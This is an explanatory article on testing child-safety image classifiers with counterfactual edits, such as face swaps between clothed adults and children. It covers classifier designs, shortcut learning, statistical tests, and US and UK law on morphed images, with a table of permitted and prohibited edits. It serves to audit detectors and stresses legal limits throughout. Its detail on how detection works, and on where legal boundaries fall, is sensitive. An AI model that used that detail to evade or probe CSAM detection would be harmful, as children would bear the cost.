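# Counterfactual image edits for probing which concepts a child-safety classifier uses

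## What a child-safety image classifier must recognise, and what an edit can test

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. People who work in the field prefer the term to "child pornography" because it emphasises the harm to the child. *Overview Terminology Guidelines 2025*, from ECPAT, an international network against child sexual exploitation, defines a child as any person below 18. Platforms, hotlines and police forces receive far more pictures than people can look at, so software screens them first. A child-safety image classifier is a model that scores how likely a picture is to be CSAM, including pictures that nobody has reported before. One way to learn what drives the score is to make a counterfactual edit, which changes a single feature of a lawful picture, and see whether the score changes.

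Definitions of CSAM vary. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) includes pictures of children in no sexual situation if adults use them for sexual purposes. A classifier has only the pixels, which don't show how anyone uses a picture, so developers work with a narrower definition based on what the picture shows. RCPD is a test set of 2,138 annotated pictures that Brazil's Federal Police hold and that only they can run. Its labels count a picture as CSAM when it shows a child of up to 13 together with nudity or sexual activity, so results on RCPD reflect an age limit well below 18.

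### Known pictures and new ones

Services detect CSAM with hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching finds known material by turning a file into a digital fingerprint and looking it up in a database of fingerprints from confirmed CSAM. Finding new material requires a classifier, an algorithm that sorts new items by what it has learned from old ones. *Technical Innovation* (2025), from Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds detection tools for platforms and investigators, compares this to a spam filter. According to *CSAM Detection*, from the commercial moderation company Hive, Hive's service hashes an incoming picture first and passes it to the classifier if the database returns no match.

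Most of what these tools flag is suspected new material. Thorn (2026) reports that in 2025 its Safer product matched nearly 1.5 million known files and classified more than 3.8 million as suspected novel CSAM. The second figure counts a model's predictions. Thorn explains that once reviewers verify a novel file, its hash can be added to the library, which makes it known material.

Counterfactual edits can test which features drive a classifier's score, but they are not useful for studying hash matching. Hash matching looks up an image's fingerprint in a database without recognising children or sexual content. A lawful family photograph should match nothing in the database, however a tester edits its background.

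### Two concepts, one forbidden combination

The classifier has to recognise images that contain both an apparent minor (a person who looks under 18, whatever their real age) and sexual content, not just one of the two.

| | No sexual content | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| **Apparent adult** | Everyday photographs of adults. Can be lawful to hold. | Adult pornography. Can be lawful to hold. |
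| **Apparent minor** | Everyday photographs of children. Can be lawful to hold. | CSAM. Testers may not make or hold it. |

"Can be" means subject to conditions of consent, origin and national law. The bottom right cell is the missing combination, which the classifier is meant to detect but an outside tester can never give it.

Neither age nor sexual content, the two axes of the table, has a clear boundary. On age, Laranjeira and colleagues cite a study in which medical experts in adolescent development mistook two out of three images of young-looking adult women for images of adolescents. Nudity is an unreliable proxy for sexual content. In *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) worked with 7,688 fully annotated pictures from the Polish hotline NASK-Dyżurnet, where only hotline staff could see the illegal ones.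 Intimate body parts were visible in over 9% of the pictures in the neutral class, which includes nudist beaches and family bath photographs, but were not visible in about 12% of the pictures of sexual activity. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, a commercial general content filter, also treats nudity and sexual activity separately. According to its documentation, a picture can score 0.99 for "no sexual activity" and still score high for nudity, because separate parts of the model produce the two scores.

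### Three designs, and what each lets a tester see

The most direct design is a single network that takes in an image and outputs a category. In the Forensic Focus interview *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff, Head of Data Science, Thorn*, Portnoff describes a deep-learning classifier with three categories (CSAM, adult pornography and benign), which Thorn keeps retraining on cases where it confused the first two. Those two categories are at the bottom and top of the table's right-hand column, so confusing them is a mistake about age.

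An outside tester sees only the classifier's output. Hive's service, which it built with Thorn, returns three scores that add up to 1: *c* for CSAM, *p* for pornography without children, and *o* for everything else. These scores partly separate sexual content from apparent age. The sum *c* + *p* is the model's estimate that the picture is sexual, and the ratio *c* / (*c* + *p*) is roughly its estimate of age if the picture is sexual. But on a holiday snapshot *o* is near 1, whether the picture shows a child on a swing or an empty car park, and the ratio divides one tiny number by another. The output therefore carries almost no information about apparent age in the pictures where a tester can lawfully vary age most freely. Other vendors use different formats. Crisp Thinking's *Understanding Classification Responses* describes a set of category weights plus an overall CSAM likelihood that need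 not equal their sum, so a tester has to choose one number before starting and use it throughout.

The second design uses one model to estimate age and another to judge sexual content, and a rule flags the picture only if both results are positive. Gutfeter and colleagues designed their system this way partly because separate results are easier to interpret when the developers cannot look at the data. This design is also the easiest for a tester to inspect, because each model has its own output. The tester can check the age model on clothed portraits and the sexual-content model on pictures of adults, without using sexual images of children.

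In *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025), Thorn objects to a version of this design, arguing that general moderation tools may simply pair age recognition with adult pornography, which "differs drastically from CSAM content". It says its own models learn from confirmed CSAM. Thorn sells these models, but there is independent support for its claim that the two kinds of material differ. When Gutfeter and colleagues trained their sexual-content model only on adult pornography and everyday photographs, its accuracy on the hotline's pictures fell from 89.57% to 70.99%. They suggest differing definitions of sexual content as one cause, and the many near-identical video frames in the pornography set may also have lowered accuracy. The drop is evidence against the training data, not against the split into two models, because the version that scored 89.57% was also meant to be used alongside a separate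 age estimator.

In July 2026 Thorn added three separate, optional classifiers to Safer, for nudity, apparent maturity and sexual content, to help moderators decide which suspected files to review first. Their labels do not explain the main CSAM score, because they come from additional models and the CSAM classifier may have computed its score in a different way.

In the third design, one or more general networks turn the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and a small classifier is trained on those embeddings. Hive's classifier works this way, so a product that looks like the first design from outside can actually use the third. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly documented example. It uses seven existing models for proxy tasks, which are lawful tasks related to CSAM detection, such as nudity classification, age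 and gender estimation, pose, objects and scene type. Together the models produce 7,041 numbers per picture, which are compressed to 753 and passed to XGBoost, a decision-tree method. Only the XGBoost model learns from CSAM, so everything else can be shared and inspected.

With access to such a system, a tester can measure how much each block of numbers contributes to the verdict, but the blocks' names are only partly reliable guides to what they encode. A police expert who examined how the features grouped RCPD's pictures found that the nudity model's numbers also separated people by gender. The age and gender model's numbers did not group pictures consistently by either trait and tended to put pictures of the same individual together. Showing that the nudity block affects the verdict therefore does not establish that nudity itself does.

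### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that appears alongside the target in the training data and that the model relies on instead of the target. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), a paper on training image classifiers, describes shortcuts as easy, non-causal rules that fail when the data change, and traces many of them to backgrounds and other context in the training images.

A classifier could rely on several cues that often accompany CSAM but do not define it. Bare skin is the oldest, since early detectors measured skin exposure directly. Swimwear is a related cue, and the nudity features in Ernesto and colleagues' system placed girls in swimwear near adult pornography and boys in swimwear further away. Bedrooms are another, because Laranjeira and colleagues found that most residential scenes in RCPD were associated with the CSAM label, as were teddy bears. Poor image quality could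 also become a cue if seized pictures are mostly dim phone photographs and the harmless training pictures come from photo libraries. A missing face could too, because Ernesto and colleagues' age features default to zeros without one, and in RCPD one cluster of pictures with no face, or a hard-to-detect one, was mostly CSAM. A model could learn to treat the zeros as evidence of CSAM, which would raise its score for a harmless photograph of somebody's hands.

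The clearest real case comes from Gutfeter and colleagues, whose first model, trained only on the hotline's pictures, wrongly flagged ordinary photographs of people with food or other objects near their mouths, photographs with a bed in them, and some close-ups of hands. The hotline's collection held too few harmless pictures to teach it otherwise. The model's overall accuracy gave little hint of these errors, at 98.40% on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and 89.57% on the hotline's own pictures. After the team added everyday photographs to an early training stage, the false alarms disappeared, but accuracy on the hotline's pictures rose by only about half a percentage point.

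A classifier could score well on RCPD without recognising age, which is half of its task. The dataset contains 836 CSAM pictures, 286 of adult pornography and 1,016 others, half of which show no people. Suppose a model flags every nude or sexual picture, without error and regardless of age. If none of the 1,016 other pictures contains nudity, the model would catch all 836 CSAM pictures, wrongly flag the 286 and clear the rest. Its accuracy would be 86.6%, and its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of CSAM it catches and the share of other pictures it clears) would be 89.0%.

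| Test set | CSAM caught | Other pictures cleared | Balanced accuracy of the age-blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPD's actual mix | 100% | 78% | 89% |
| Equal numbers in all four cells of the table above | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| CSAM and adult pornography only | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The last row is chance performance. The worry has some basis, since nudity features alone reached 90.5% on RCPD's validation pictures, a result that Ernesto and colleagues themselves link to the set's composition. Laranjeira and colleagues had already called for benchmarks with a better balance of adult pornography and harmless photographs of children. Balance helps with the shortcuts someone has thought of, but not with unexpected ones such as sandwiches.

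### From correlation to cause

Gutfeter and colleagues found the bed problem by looking at mistakes, as most such problems are found, but the mistakes don't show which feature raised the score. In photographs with beds, people are often lying down, they may have bare arms, the light is lower, and the camera is closer. Any of these could have raised the score instead of the bed. Comparing different pictures shows only that a feature goes together with high scores, unless the pictures match in everything else, which they never quite do.

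A trained classifier is a fixed function of the pixels, so the same picture gives the same score every time. If a tester replaces only the bed with a sofa and the score changes, the replacement caused the change. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as finding out what a model relies on "interventionally, not correlationally". Its example is a small classifier on top of embeddings, the third design above, which had learned to tell freight cars from passenger cars. Edits showed that the classifier relied on two irrelevant features, rail tracks and graffiti. For the tracks, the method produced 40 edits that verifiably flipped the classifier's answer. Earlier researchers had reported the reliance on graffiti, but the reliance on tracks was a new finding.

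The weak point is "leaves the rest alone". Editing software leaves traces such as smoothed texture, a faint seam or a slight shift in colour, and a classifier may respond to those. *RoentMod* (2025), which applies the approach to chest X-rays, notes that an earlier editing method hallucinated, that is, it put in details that did not belong, and that radiologists had not checked its pictures. The remedy is a control edit, which adds the same kind of traces and leaves the tested feature as it was: one kitchen swapped for another kitchen, say. With *f* for the classifier's score and *n* for the number of pairs, the quantity of interest is the paired score change:

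D = (1/*n*) × Σ [ *f*(edited picture) − *f*(control picture) ]

Suppose, hypothetically, that photographs of clothed adults score 0.09 on average in bedrooms and 0.03 in kitchens. An edit can test how much of this 0.06 gap is due to the bedroom itself. Replacing the kitchens with bedrooms raises the kitchen photographs' average to 0.040, while replacing them with different kitchens raises it to 0.035. The paired score change is 0.005, so the bedroom itself explains about a twelfth of the gap, and something else about bedroom photographs explains the rest.

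### Which edits should move the score

Whether a changed score indicates a fault depends on what the edit changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses the example of a classifier for smiling. The classifier's answer should change if an edit to the mouth makes the person smile, but if it changes after an edit to something unrelated to smiling, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

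How a child-safety classifier should respond to an edit depends on which output the tester reads. Making a clothed adult look older or younger should change an age estimate but not a sexual-content score. The CSAM score should stay low throughout, because a clothed person of any age in an ordinary setting is not CSAM. Changing the wallpaper, or an adult's coat to a swimsuit, should affect neither the age estimate nor the CSAM score. A slight blur should make no difference, but a heavy blur destroys the evidence of age, so the model should become less certain. The edits that should raise the CSAM score are those that would combine a child with sexual content, and no tester may make them. Edits to lawful pictures are therefore much better at revealing that a classifier reacts to the wrong features than at confirming that it reacts to the right ones.

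Forensic experts use context, which is a serious objection to making the score ignore it. Laranjeira and colleagues report that investigators look at the setting and at signs of a child's environment, such as toys, when a picture is ambiguous, and argue that residential cues could help with triage. If bedrooms really are more common in abuse images, a model that gives them some weight is using true information. Whether that weight is appropriate probably depends on whether the bedroom adds to evidence of a minor and sexual content or replaces it. Letting the background decide an unclear case may be defensible. But a bedroom that raises the score of a clothed adult reading in bed does so when the picture contains no minor and no sexual content, and a paired edit on lawful pictures can detect this.

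Four kinds of evidence can help show which features a classifier uses: controlled edits of lawful pictures, audits using ordinary, unedited photographs, tests on a network's internal activations, and tests that police run on real abuse images. They differ in how firmly they establish that a feature causes the classifier's output, and in how closely the images they use resemble those the classifier is meant to detect.

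## Which edits are lawful

American and British statutes both forbid keeping a sexual picture made by putting a child's face on a nude adult's body, even if both original photographs were legal. The legal status of edits that keep every picture clothed and ordinary is mostly inferred from what the statutes forbid, because the leading cases concern sexual pictures of children, not tests on ordinary ones.

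### The American rule on identifiable children

Federal law still uses the term "child pornography", and section 2256(8)(C) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines it to include any picture created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Courts call such pictures morphed images. A minor is anyone under 18, and is identifiable if people could recognise them as a real person by face, likeness or some other distinguishing feature. Prosecutors need not prove who the person is. The definition also covers someone who is now an adult if the picture was made using an image of them as a minor.

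Sexually explicit conduct includes the "lascivious exhibition" of a minor's genitals or pubic area, even without a sex act. In *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (2020), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recalls an earlier case in which it upheld a man's conviction for covert pictures of his stepdaughters, which he had cropped to change their focus. Cropping by a tester is therefore an edit like any other and can change a picture's legal status.

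In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, and in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it allowed states to ban possession as well as distribution. Congress widened the federal ban in 1996 to include morphed images and "virtual" pictures, which look like sexual pictures of children but use no real child.

The Supreme Court struck down the ban on virtual pictures in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). These pictures use young-looking adults or computer imaging, so nobody abuses a child to make them, and the Court worried that the ban would reach serious treatments of teenage sexuality such as *Romeo and Juliet*. The Court did not decide whether the ban on morphed images was constitutional, but said that they involve the interests of real children and are in that respect closer to the material in *Ferber*.

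A tester should not read the 2002 decision as permission to generate pictures of imaginary children. The Court noted that obscenity law could still apply to some virtual pictures, and in 2003 Congress passed a new ban on computer-generated images indistinguishable from sexual images of a real minor.

### Why the appeals courts disagree about morphed images

In 2002, the Supreme Court left open whether the First Amendment protects morphed images of real children. The Second Circuit in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011) and the Sixth Circuit in *Doe v. Boland* (2012) both held that it does not. As the Fifth Circuit summarises them, both decisions rest on the harm to the child's reputation and emotional wellbeing, which occurs whether or not the body in the picture is the child's own. The Sixth Circuit added that banning these pictures doesn't threaten literature or film the way banning young-looking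 adult actors did.

*Boland* is the case closest to a tester's situation. Boland, a lawyer and expert witness, altered stock photographs of two real girls to show courts how hard it can be to tell an edited picture from a real one. Their families sued him, and the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of damages even though he had a professional purpose and had started from innocent photographs. Section 2256(8)(C) likewise depends on what a picture appears to show and contains no exception for research or safety testing, so any protection for testers would have to come from another law.

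In *United States of America v. Jeffrey A. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit reasoned differently. Anderson had put his eleven-year-old half-sister's face on a sexual picture of two adults and sent it to her. The court relied on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court refused to exclude videos of animal cruelty from free-speech protection and explained that child pornography is unprotected because producing it involves the sexual abuse of children. Nobody had abused a child to produce Anderson's picture, so the Eighth Circuit declined to treat it as automatically unprotected. It had ruled against a morphed image in 2005, but the body in that picture was also a minor's.

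Anderson still lost, because the court found that the restriction survived strict scrutiny, which allows a law to restrict protected speech only if it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The court found a compelling interest in protecting the girl, whom the picture harmed directly, and no less restrictive way to protect her than forbidding him to send it. It also said that this interest can exist however unconvincing the picture is and however few people see it at first. Arguing that an edit was crude and seen only by a small team would therefore be a weak defence.

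In *Mecham*, a man had put his grandchildren's faces on adult pornography, and prosecutors charged him only with possession. The Fifth Circuit sided with the Second and Sixth, holding that the First Amendment does not protect a morphed image because it depicts an identifiable child. It thought the Eighth Circuit had read too much into *Stevens*, which discusses child pornography in one paragraph and never mentions reputational or emotional harm. It added that if only records of abuse were unprotected, long-standing bans on lewd pictures of real children would also cover less. The court upheld the conviction but ordered resentencing because of a separate issue.

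The disagreement has little practical value for a tester, because the Eighth Circuit still upheld the statute as applied to Anderson. Anderson had distributed his picture, so the ruling left some room for argument about possession. Mecham argued that punishing mere possession would fail strict scrutiny, but the Fifth Circuit did not need to decide that. It also left open a privacy defence for purely private possession, which Mecham had not raised. These are arguments for a defendant to try after being charged. The privacy argument comes from a case about obscene material and would probably be weak for a company or university that kept such pictures on its servers.

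### Pseudo-photographs and prohibited images in the United Kingdom

British law doesn't require an identifiable child. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of anyone under 18, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) confirms that this includes AI-generated images, and that creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is already illegal.

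The 1978 Act also treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. This covers a child's face on an adult's body. It also covers a nude picture of an adult whom software has made look younger, so a tester could not defend it by saying that everyone who posed was over 18. The Act applies to indecent pictures, a broader category than "sexually explicit conduct" in American law.

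Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers a separate category called prohibited images, which are pornographic and grossly offensive images of children that do not pass for photographs, such as drawings and cartoons. Turning a forbidden edit into a cartoon therefore doesn't make it safe to use as a test image.

### New offences for image-making software

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, adds an offence covering tools made or adapted for creating CSAM. Section 72 makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply such a tool, which can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. Sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. According to the government's factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise AI models to produce abuse images,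 and ordinary AI developers do not commit it when others misuse their models. A general photo editor that a tester uses on clothed portraits should therefore fall outside the offence, although this is an inference.

The offence has a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A classifier tester accused of the offence would have to prove this defence, and it covers only the tool, not any pictures the tool produces. The older image offences have their own defences, which the accused must also prove, and nobody should plan an experiment around one.

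In late August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked sections 72 to 74 as not in force. Under section 255, provisions without their own start date take effect on a date ministers set by regulations. The August text also marked the new pornography offences as not in force, and those took effect in November, so a tester needs to check for later regulations before relying on that text.

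Edits to images of adults have legal limits too. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make or supply a tool for creating such images. It is a defence to prove that the accused took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the person shown. These rules matter because changing how much skin an adult shows is the main lawful way to test whether a child-safety classifier reacts to bare skin. Replacing a coat with a swimsuit may not create an intimate image, but it is easier to ask for the adult's consent than to argue over whether it does.

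### What the technology testing defence covers

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations creating defences for people they have authorised to test technology. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026. The section does not itself authorise anyone, so a tester needs both regulations that create the defence and an authorisation under them, either personally or through an organisation. The regulations can provide for conditions and fees.

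The larger obstacle is that the Act allows testing only to find out whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether someone could use it to do so. That description fits an image generator but not a CSAM classifier, which only scores existing pictures. On a plain reading, a laboratory could obtain authorisation to test whether a generator will produce abuse images, but not to make such images to test a classifier. This is an inference from the wording, and no court ruling supports it.

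The Act also covers activities carried out "in connection with" testing, so the defence might cover an authorised laboratory's use of a classifier to sort the output of a generator it is examining. The laboratory might learn something about the classifier along the way, but its purpose would still have to be learning about the generator. A project that set out to measure the classifier's response to age or nudity would have a different purpose.

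The defence can cover only the offences listed in section 112. These include making and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing prohibited images and the new image-generator offence, but not the offence concerning pornography in which adults pretend to be under 16. Ministers can change the list by regulations.

### Adults who pretend to be under 16

Pornography in which adult performers play teenagers might have seemed the closest lawful substitute for the missing combination. It combines sexual content with cues of youth, everyone in it is an adult, and a tester could compare it with pictures of the same performers looking their age. *Free Speech Coalition* protects this material in the United States when it is not obscene, and a British researcher might reasonably have assumed that it was lawful in Britain too.

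That assumption no longer holds in England and Wales. On 6 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reported that new pornography offences had taken effect that day. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: Offences relating to pornography* (2026), the official guidance, confirms that they apply in England and Wales. Section 107 of the Act creates the relevant offence by adding a section 67H to an earlier statute of 2008. It covers a pornographic picture if a reasonable person would think that:

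- it explicitly and realistically shows two people engaged in sexual activity with each other;
- both people are real; and
- at least one of them is under 16 or is pretending to be.

Possession carries up to three years in prison and publication up to five. The law firm PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the new offences also cover AI-generated or edited images if a reasonable person would think they show real people.

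Under the Act, a performer does not count as pretending to be under 16 if it is "fanciful" that they really are. A visibly middle-aged actor in a school uniform would probably fall outside the offence. That picture would be almost useless for testing whether a classifier recognises apparent age, because the classifier should label the actor an adult. A more convincing performance would make a more useful test, but the offence would cover it more clearly.

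The limit of 16 does not make it lawful to edit a sexual picture of an adult so that they look 16 or 17. Under the 1978 Act, such an edit creates a pseudo-photograph of a child.

The law also takes account of sound and information that come with a picture. A title or dataset label could therefore help bring a picture of adults within the offence, so testers need to check labels as well as pictures. Legal 500's *New Pornography Laws* (2026) warns that the offence also applies to files people downloaded years ago. Related offences on strangulation and on sex between relatives took effect on the same day. Researchers often use adult pornography as a comparison set for CSAM, so a British laboratory with an old collection may now hold illegal files without having added anything to it.

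A person who can prove a legitimate reason for having the picture has a defence. Legal 500 gives the example of someone who keeps a threatening message as evidence for the police. Testing a child-safety classifier might also qualify, but the wording doesn't expressly include it. Prosecutors need the Director of Public Prosecutions' consent to bring a case, which makes a prosecution of genuine researchers less likely but doesn't make their collection lawful.

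The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse required member states to criminalise sexual pictures of people who appear to be children, but let each state decide whether to exempt pictures of people who were actually adults. A collection of sexual pictures of young-looking adults could therefore be lawful in one member state and illegal in another.

### Consent to the use of photographs

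Consent does not make a prohibited edit lawful. Section 2256(8)(C) does not mention consent, and parents cannot consent to an indecent picture of their child. For ordinary edits in which the child is clothed, consent remains a separate question even when the edit complies with criminal law.

Parents who post a family photograph have not agreed to let a tester put their child's face on another body and run the result through software that looks for child abuse. If the classifier runs on a company's servers, a false alarm could send the picture to a human reviewer or lead to a report. Parents can give informed permission only if the tester explains the edits, names the companies that will receive the pictures and says what will happen if the software flags one. Children old enough to understand should also have a say.

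There are good reasons not to treat a famous child's face as free material, even though the photographs are public, plentiful and often show the same person at many ages, and a private experiment arguably adds very little to the child's exposure. The child did not choose to be famous, and the publicity was for something else. Fame also makes the child easier to recognise, so a leaked or badly chosen edit would do more damage than one showing an unknown face. The courts' concern with reputational harm in *Hotaling*, *Boland* and *Mecham* arose from sexual pictures and does not make a clothed edit illegal, but it is another good reason not to use a recognisable child's face freely.

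Adults who donate their own childhood photographs are a better source, because they can understand the experiment, agree to it and later withdraw. American law still treats such a photograph as an image of a minor, so no additional edits become lawful because the donor is now an adult. Researchers who use computer-generated faces don't need to ask a family for permission, but a generated face may resemble a real child, and British law forbids an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child whether or not the child exists.

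### Permitted and prohibited edits

If either picture in a face swap shows a child, both the picture that supplies the face and the one that receives it need to be ordinary clothed pictures. Neither can have a sexualised pose or setting, because a clothed picture can still be indecent. Testers should check every picture before an automated run, since software that pairs files at random could put a child's face into an overlooked nude picture.

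"Probably lawful" in the table is an inference from the American and British statutes and not a ruling. It assumes that the tester obtained the pictures lawfully and has the necessary consent.

| Starting picture | Edit | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed adult in an ordinary setting | Swap in another clothed adult's face, or make the person look older or younger | Probably lawful | Inference: the result has no sexual content |
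| Clothed adult and clothed child, both in ordinary pictures | Swap faces in either direction | Probably lawful | Inference: neither the originals nor the results have sexual content |
| Clothed child in an ordinary setting | Change the background to another ordinary one, or reduce image quality | Probably lawful | Inference: the child's body, clothing and pose stay the same |
| Adult who clearly looks adult | Change how much skin is visible | Probably lawful with that adult's consent | Inference; an intimate result without consent can be an offence in England and Wales |
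| Adult pornography whose performers clearly look adult | Change the background or image quality | Probably lawful with the performers' consent, if the collection contains no banned category | Inference; the categories banned in England and Wales grew in November 2026 |
| Pornography in which adults pretend to be under 16 | None; keeping the picture is enough | Prohibited in England and Wales unless a defence applies | Statute; whether classifier testing is a legitimate reason is undecided |
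| Nude or sexual picture of anyone | Add a child's face or body, or make anyone look under 18 | Prohibited | Statutes; *Mecham* and *Anderson* upheld convictions for adding a real child's face |
| Any picture of a child | Remove clothing, or add nudity or sexual content | Prohibited | Statutes on indecent or sexually explicit images |
| CSAM, whether photographed, edited or generated | Any edit, or none | Prohibited | Statutes |

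## Experiments that change age and swap faces

Swapping faces between ordinary pictures of an adult and a child changes apparent age and leaves the rest of each picture almost unchanged. A second swap, between two adults, serves as the control. Every picture shows a clothed person in an everyday setting, as the legal limits in the previous section require.

The relevant score comes from a minor detector, a model (or one output of a larger system) that estimates how likely a picture is to show someone under 18. A combined CSAM score is a poor substitute because it should stay low for clothed people of any age, so an unchanged score would not show whether the classifier had detected the change of face.

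### The swap, step by step

1. Choose a base picture of a clothed adult and two donor pictures, one of a child and one of a second adult. The three should match in head angle, lighting, expression, sharpness and the size of the face in the frame. The two donors should also match each other in gender and skin tone, or the comparison will mix those with age.
2. Put the child's face on the base picture. This is the age edit.
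3. Put the second adult's face on the same base picture, with the same software and settings. This is the control edit.
4. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the test how old the person in each result looks and whether anything else seems different. Discard the pair if the age edit doesn't look under 18 or if the control does.
5. Score the original, the age edit and the control, all saved at the same resolution and with the same compression.
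6. Repeat with many base pictures and many donors.

Matching the pictures for pose and lighting reduces the marks left by editing, because software has to bend a face that points a different way from the one it replaces and recolour a face lit differently. Step 4 comes before step 5 because a tester who already knows the scores will tend to find reasons to discard pairs with inconvenient results.

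The two donors are different people, so a change in score could come from a feature of one face that is unrelated to age. Averaging over many donors removes most of this effect. A neater solution is to have adults donate childhood and recent photographs of themselves, so that both faces come from the same person. Photographs of one donor at 6, 10, 14, 18 and 30 would also show whether the score falls gradually with age or drops at some point. Childhood photographs are often faded scans, however, so the tester has to give the recent photograph the same grain and colour before swapping it in.

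### Turning scores into a result

For each pair, let *a* be the score of the age edit, *c* the score of the control and *o* the score of the original. The paired score change D is then the average of *a* − *c* over all *n* pairs, and here it estimates the effect of age. A second average measures what a swap does when apparent age stays the same:

E = (1/*n*) × Σ (*c* − *o*)

Many systems act on a yes-or-no decision, so the tester also measures how often the age edit changes that decision. The tester fixes a threshold in advance, then counts the pairs in which the control scores below it and the age edit scores at or above it (*n*₊), and the pairs in which the reverse happens (*n*₋). The share of decisions that flip is (*n*₊ + *n*₋)/*n*, and the net share is (*n*₊ − *n*₋)/*n*.

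The total share of labels that flip can differ widely from the net share that flip in one direction. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, tested a classifier that labels celebrity faces as attractive or not. Brightening the pictures flipped 19.2% of the labels, but almost equally in both directions, so the net share was −0.1%. Giving people brown hair and pale skin flipped 18.6%, of which 94% changed to "attractive", so the net share was 16.4%. Judged by the total alone, brightness would look like the bigger problem, although its effect was erratic and the change in hair and skin colour pushed the classifier mostly towards "attractive".

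A sign-flip permutation test suits the paired scores. If the child's face made no difference, the age edit and the control would be interchangeable within each pair, and every difference *a* − *c* would be as likely to be negative as positive. The tester gives each difference a random sign, recomputes the mean, repeats this about ten thousand times and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the real D. With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, even if every score rises. A result below 0.05 therefore needs at least six pairs, and a useful experiment needs far more. A paired t-test gives similar answers on large samples, but the permutation test doesn't require normally distributed differences, which matters because classifier scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

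For flips, the exact version of McNemar's test serves the same purpose. It ignores pairs in which both decisions agree and compares the split between upward and downward flips with what fair coin tosses would produce. Nine upward flips and one downward flip give a p-value of about 0.02, whether they come from 20 pairs or 2,000. The net share should therefore be reported with the p-value, since it is 40% for 20 pairs but 0.4% for 2,000.

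Both tests give wrong results if the tester treats pairs that share a donor as independent. If fifty base pictures all receive the same child's face, the results mostly measure the effect of that one face. In the permutation test, flipping the signs of all of a donor's pairs together corrects this.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a minor detector gives a photograph of a clothed adult a score of 0.12. The score rises to 0.71 when the adult's face is replaced with a child's, and to 0.18 when it is replaced with another adult's.

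| Picture | Score | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Original adult | 0.12 | |
| Adult-to-adult swap (control) | 0.18 | 0.06, due to editing |
| Adult-to-child swap | 0.71 | 0.53, due to age |

Without the control, the tester would have attributed the full 0.59 to age. At a threshold of 0.5, the decision flips for the child's face but not for the control.

The 0.06 labelled "due to editing" also includes any effect of the second adult's face. The subtraction further assumes that editing adds the same amount to both swapped pictures, which is doubtful because scores between 0 and 1 have less room to move near the ends. A common alternative is to convert each score *s* to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and subtract those. Editing then accounts for 0.48 and age for 2.41, which raises editing's share of the total from a tenth to about a sixth. Age accounts for most of the total on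 either scale. If the larger effect depended on which scale was used, the tester would have no firm result.

### Face cues against body cues

A child's face on a clothed adult's body sets two cues to age against each other, and so does an adult's face on a clothed child's body. Together with the two matching combinations they make a complete design, again with invented scores:

| | Adult's face | Child's face |
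|---|---|---|
| **Clothed adult's body** | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| **Clothed child's body** | 0.34 | 0.86 |

All four pictures are made by swapping, even those where the face and body match. Replacing an adult's face with a child's raises the score by 0.53 on the adult's body and 0.52 on the child's, an average of 0.525. Replacing the adult's body with a child's raises it by 0.16 with the adult's face and 0.15 with the child's, an average of 0.155. The face therefore affects this detector's score more than three times as much as the body does.

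The design also deals with a weakness of the simple swap. A child's face needs more stretching to fit an adult's head than another adult's face does, so the mismatched pictures probably carry stronger editing traces than the control. If these extra traces add the same amount *e* to both mismatched scores, *e* enters the face effect once with a plus sign (on the adult's body) and once with a minus sign (on the child's body), and it cancels. The same happens in the body effect. It doesn't cancel when the tester compares the face's effect on one body with its effect on the other, so a small difference between the two is unreliable.

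"Body" here means everything outside the swapped region, including clothes, hands, toys on the floor and a person's height against a door frame. Using plain clothing and a plain background removes some of these cues. Hair usually stays with the body, so a face swap probably understates how much the whole head contributes.

Many age estimators crop the picture to the face before doing anything else, so they can show a face effect but no body effect. For those models, the experiment only confirms how they work, and the pressing question is what happens with pictures that have no usable face. The tests run by police cover this. A large body effect would raise a different concern, since it could mean that a short adult in a school-style jumper gets a high score despite having an unmistakably adult face.

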